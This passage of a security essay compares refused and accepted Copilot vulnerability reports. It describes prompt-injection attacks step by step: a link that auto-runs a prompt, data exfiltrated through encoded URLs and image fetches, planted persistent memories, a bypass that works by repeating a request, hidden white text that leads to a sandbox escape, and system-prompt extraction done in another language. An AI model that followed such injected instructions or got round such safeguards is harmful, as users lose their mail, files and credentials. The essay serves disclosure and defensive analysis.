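Microsoft does try to keep the prompt hidden, and in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Rehberger describes the company putting increasing effort into this. He once got around the protection by asking Copilot to print the prompt in German, but Copilot refused when he tried again before his talk. He doesn't connect the change to Russell's reports. Microsoft evidently considers disclosure worth preventing even though it won't call it a vulnerability. These positions are consistent if hardening the product and accepting a report are separate decisions.

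The best evidence for Russell's side came from researchers at the security company Varonis, who used Copilot's answers about itself to build an attack. Xakep's Russian account, *Уязвимости в Microsoft Copilot позволяли извлекать данные из подключенных приложений* (2026), explains that they wanted a link that would make Copilot run a prompt with no further action by the user. Copilot declined and explained that a prompt needed explicit confirmation. The researchers asked why, which parts of a web address controlled this, and what protections applied. Eventually Copilot told them about an undocumented setting that they could add to a link to make its prompt run automatically.

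"Every answer narrowed our search," Varonis said in a passage quoted by Security Magazine. Up to this point, the work was like Russell's reports in that one person, using their own session, had learned something about the product's internals. Microsoft would probably have closed a report that ended there.

Varonis then used the setting against someone else. The resulting attack, CoSnitch, begins when a person signed in to the consumer version of Copilot clicks a link. Copilot runs the attacker's prompt in that person's session, collects data, encodes it in base64 and adds it to an address on the attacker's server. It then fetches the address, and the request looks like those it makes when summarizing a web page. Closing the tab doesn't stop the attack.

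The victim is whoever clicks, and the boundary is between that person's account and an outsider. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, an attacker could at first take only what the victim had shared with Copilot. If the victim had connected other services, the attacker could also take passwords from the text of emails, files from Google Drive and calendar entries.

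Xakep notes that the attack gave Copilot no new permissions. Microsoft could therefore have argued, as GitHub does for its MCP server, that the assistant stayed within the user's permissions. Microsoft accepted the report anyway, under the number CVE-2026-24301 in the public catalog of software flaws.

CoSnitch also planted memories. When a user asked Copilot to summarize a web page, instructions in the page's metadata entered Copilot's permanent memory. They survived a password change and the end of all active sessions, and the user had to find and delete them by hand. Rehberger had reported much the same problem in ChatGPT, and OpenAI closed that report as a model safety issue. Microsoft assigned a single CVE number to the memory attack and the data theft, so it is unclear whether it would have accepted the memory attack alone.

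### Inside the sandbox and out of it

Another reply to Microsoft is that a sandbox is itself a boundary. This is true, and Microsoft's handling of three reports suggests it agrees. The results differed according to how far the researcher got.

Russell ran commands inside the sandbox, and Microsoft closed the report.

In 2025, researchers at the Dutch company Eye Security could run commands with elevated privileges in the Python sandbox of Copilot's business version, according to Techzine's *Critical vulnerability discovered in Copilot Enterprise*. Microsoft fixed the flaw, rated it a medium risk and paid nothing. Techzine's headline calls the flaw critical and its text describes code running on the underlying system, which suggests the researchers achieved more than Microsoft's rating implies.

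Knight (2026), in *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw*, describes how Rubrik Zero Labs, the research group of a data security company, used one Word document to get from Copilot's sandbox into Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The document contained white text on a white background. Forkast describes a five-stage chain in which the hidden text gets past Copilot's safety checks and the attacker gains higher privileges inside the sandbox. The attacker then escapes through a path traversal flaw in Azure's container management software, which gives access to files outside the permitted folder. The chain ends with a persistent connection through which the attacker can send commands and read the results.

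Microsoft paid $48,000 and patched the flaw in June 2026. CVE-2026-32193 belongs to the container software, not Copilot, which fits Microsoft's view that the injection was only the way in. But the chain also needed higher privileges inside the sandbox, the kind of access for which Eye Security had received no reward a year earlier.

The same reasoning applies to ChatGPT. In 2026 the security company Check Point found that containers belonging to different ChatGPT accounts could pass each other data, and OpenAI fixed the problem. A user who experiments in their own container affects nobody else only if the containers are isolated from each other. If they aren't, planted text could in principle make another customer's assistant leave whatever data it has put in its container where someone with a different account can collect it. A vendor could not easily say that keeping accounts separate is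 outside its promises.

### Steps that become part of a chain

A refused report may also describe one step of an attack that nobody has completed. On July 1, 2024, the AI security group Zenity Labs reported to Microsoft that it could make Microsoft 365 Copilot produce clickable links. The researchers got past Copilot's restrictions by writing in a language other than English. Zenity Labs' *Outsmarting Copilot* records that Microsoft took until August 14 to send a "disappointing response". The researchers pointed out that someone could combine the trick with indirect injection.

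They had a point, because the leaks that vendors accept often involve several steps that are minor on their own. Reprompt, which Varonis reported to Microsoft in August 2025, used a feature that lets a link open Copilot with a question already filled in. According to HackingPassion's *Microsoft Patches Copilot Vulnerability That Leaked Data with One Click* (2026), Microsoft had added a safeguard to stop such a question from sending data out, but it blocked only the first request. The attacker's prompt told Copilot to do everything twice, and the second request went through.

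On its own, the trick of asking twice would have been a bypass that affected only the researcher's own session, much like Russell's file trick. Varonis used it to take data from other people. After the victim clicked once, the attacker's server sent Copilot a series of questions, each based on the last answer. Copilot could reveal the victim's name, location, recently opened files, conversation history and holiday plans. As before, the attack crossed the boundary between the victim's account and an outsider. The Hacker News reports that the theft could continue after the victim closed the chat.

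Microsoft patched Reprompt on January 13, 2026, a week after the press reported that it had refused Russell's cases. It had received the Reprompt report five months earlier, and nothing in Varonis's account, which the Cloud Security Alliance republished, suggests that it dismissed the report. This doesn't support HackingPassion's claim that the two cases form one pattern, in which Microsoft dismisses researchers and is then proven wrong. The patch shows that Microsoft treated a demonstrated theft differently from a bypass without a victim.

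SearchLeak, another Varonis finding, is the clearest example of small weaknesses adding up. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, the version that searches a company's mail and documents. SoylentNews' *SearchLeak exploit shows why the industry's approach to LLM security fails* reproduces a press report from June 2026 that explains the sequence:

1. The attacker emails the victim a link to Copilot's search page, with a prompt in the address. The victim clicks, and Copilot runs the prompt.
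2. The prompt tells Copilot to search the victim's mail, take a piece of text from it and put that text into the address of an image.
3. Microsoft normally wraps Copilot's answers in a marker that makes the browser treat them as plain text. Copilot adds the marker only after it has finished generating the answer, and the browser has already requested the image by then.
4. Microsoft lets the page load images only from approved sites. Bing, its search engine, is one of them, so the image address points to a Bing service that fetches pictures from elsewhere, including from the attacker's server.

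SearchLeak, a chain of three flaws in Copilot, let an attacker get the subject lines and contents of emails, including one-time codes for logging in to other services, when an employee clicked a link. The attack crossed the boundary between a company's mail and the outside world. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Microsoft rated the chain critical, its highest severity rating, under CVE-2026-42824. None of the three flaws was especially worrying on its own, according to CPO Magazine's *"SearchLeak" Copilot Vulnerability Chain Turns the AI Assistant Into a Data Theft*.

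In UC Today's *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path*, Artur Bagiryan, a security manager at PwC Singapore, concludes that people shouldn't look at AI vulnerabilities in isolation. That is good advice for a company defending its own systems, but it is harder to apply when deciding which reports to accept. The steps in SearchLeak include two features people use, Copilot's ability to show images and a link's ability to fill in a question. If a feature's possible role in some future chain were enough, a triager would have to accept a report about nearly every feature. Under Microsoft's rule, the researcher has to build the chain first, which gives the triager something definite to judge.

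The drawback of the rule is that Microsoft may learn about a weak step and leave it in place until somebody completes the attack. Reprompt, CoSnitch and SearchLeak all began with a link that carried a prompt. Microsoft stopped Reprompt in January 2026 and SearchLeak in June. It added the first protections against CoSnitch in February but did not stop it completely until August 18, eight months after Varonis reported it. The attacks used different versions of Copilot or different settings, and fixing one would not necessarily have stopped the others. Still, a vendor that checked whether a stranger's link could run a prompt without the user's confirmation in every version would probably have found some of these problems itself. It could run that check after an isolated report without paying for the report or calling it a vulnerability.

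All three attacks came from one company, which demonstrated each theft from beginning to end. Comparing them with Russell's reports therefore can't separate the effect of having a victim from the effect of having a complete demonstration. The two tend to occur together, since a researcher usually has to complete the attack to show that somebody else loses data.

The table lists the reports that ended in a refusal or a repair.

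| Report | Victim other than the attacker | Data | Boundary | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, system prompt | None | Copilot's standing instructions | None, according to Microsoft | Closed |
| Russell, file-type check | None | The user's own file | None, according to Microsoft | Closed |
| Russell, sandbox commands | None | None reported | None, since the commands stayed in the sandbox | Closed |
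| Eye Security, elevated commands | None identified | None reported | Limits on privileges in the sandbox | Fixed, medium, no bounty |
| Rubrik, sandbox escape | Whoever opens the document | Whatever the attacker's connection can reach | Between the sandbox and Azure | Fixed, $48,000 bounty |
| Check Point, ChatGPT containers | Another account holder | Data placed in the container | Between accounts | Fixed |
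| Varonis, Reprompt | A Copilot user who clicks a link | Files opened, location, chat history | Between an account and an outsider | Fixed after five months |
| Varonis, CoSnitch | A Copilot user who clicks a link | Chats, memory, connected mail and files | Between an account and an outsider | Fixed after eight months |
| Varonis, SearchLeak | An employee who clicks a link | Company mail, including login codes | Between a company's data and an outsider | Fixed, critical |
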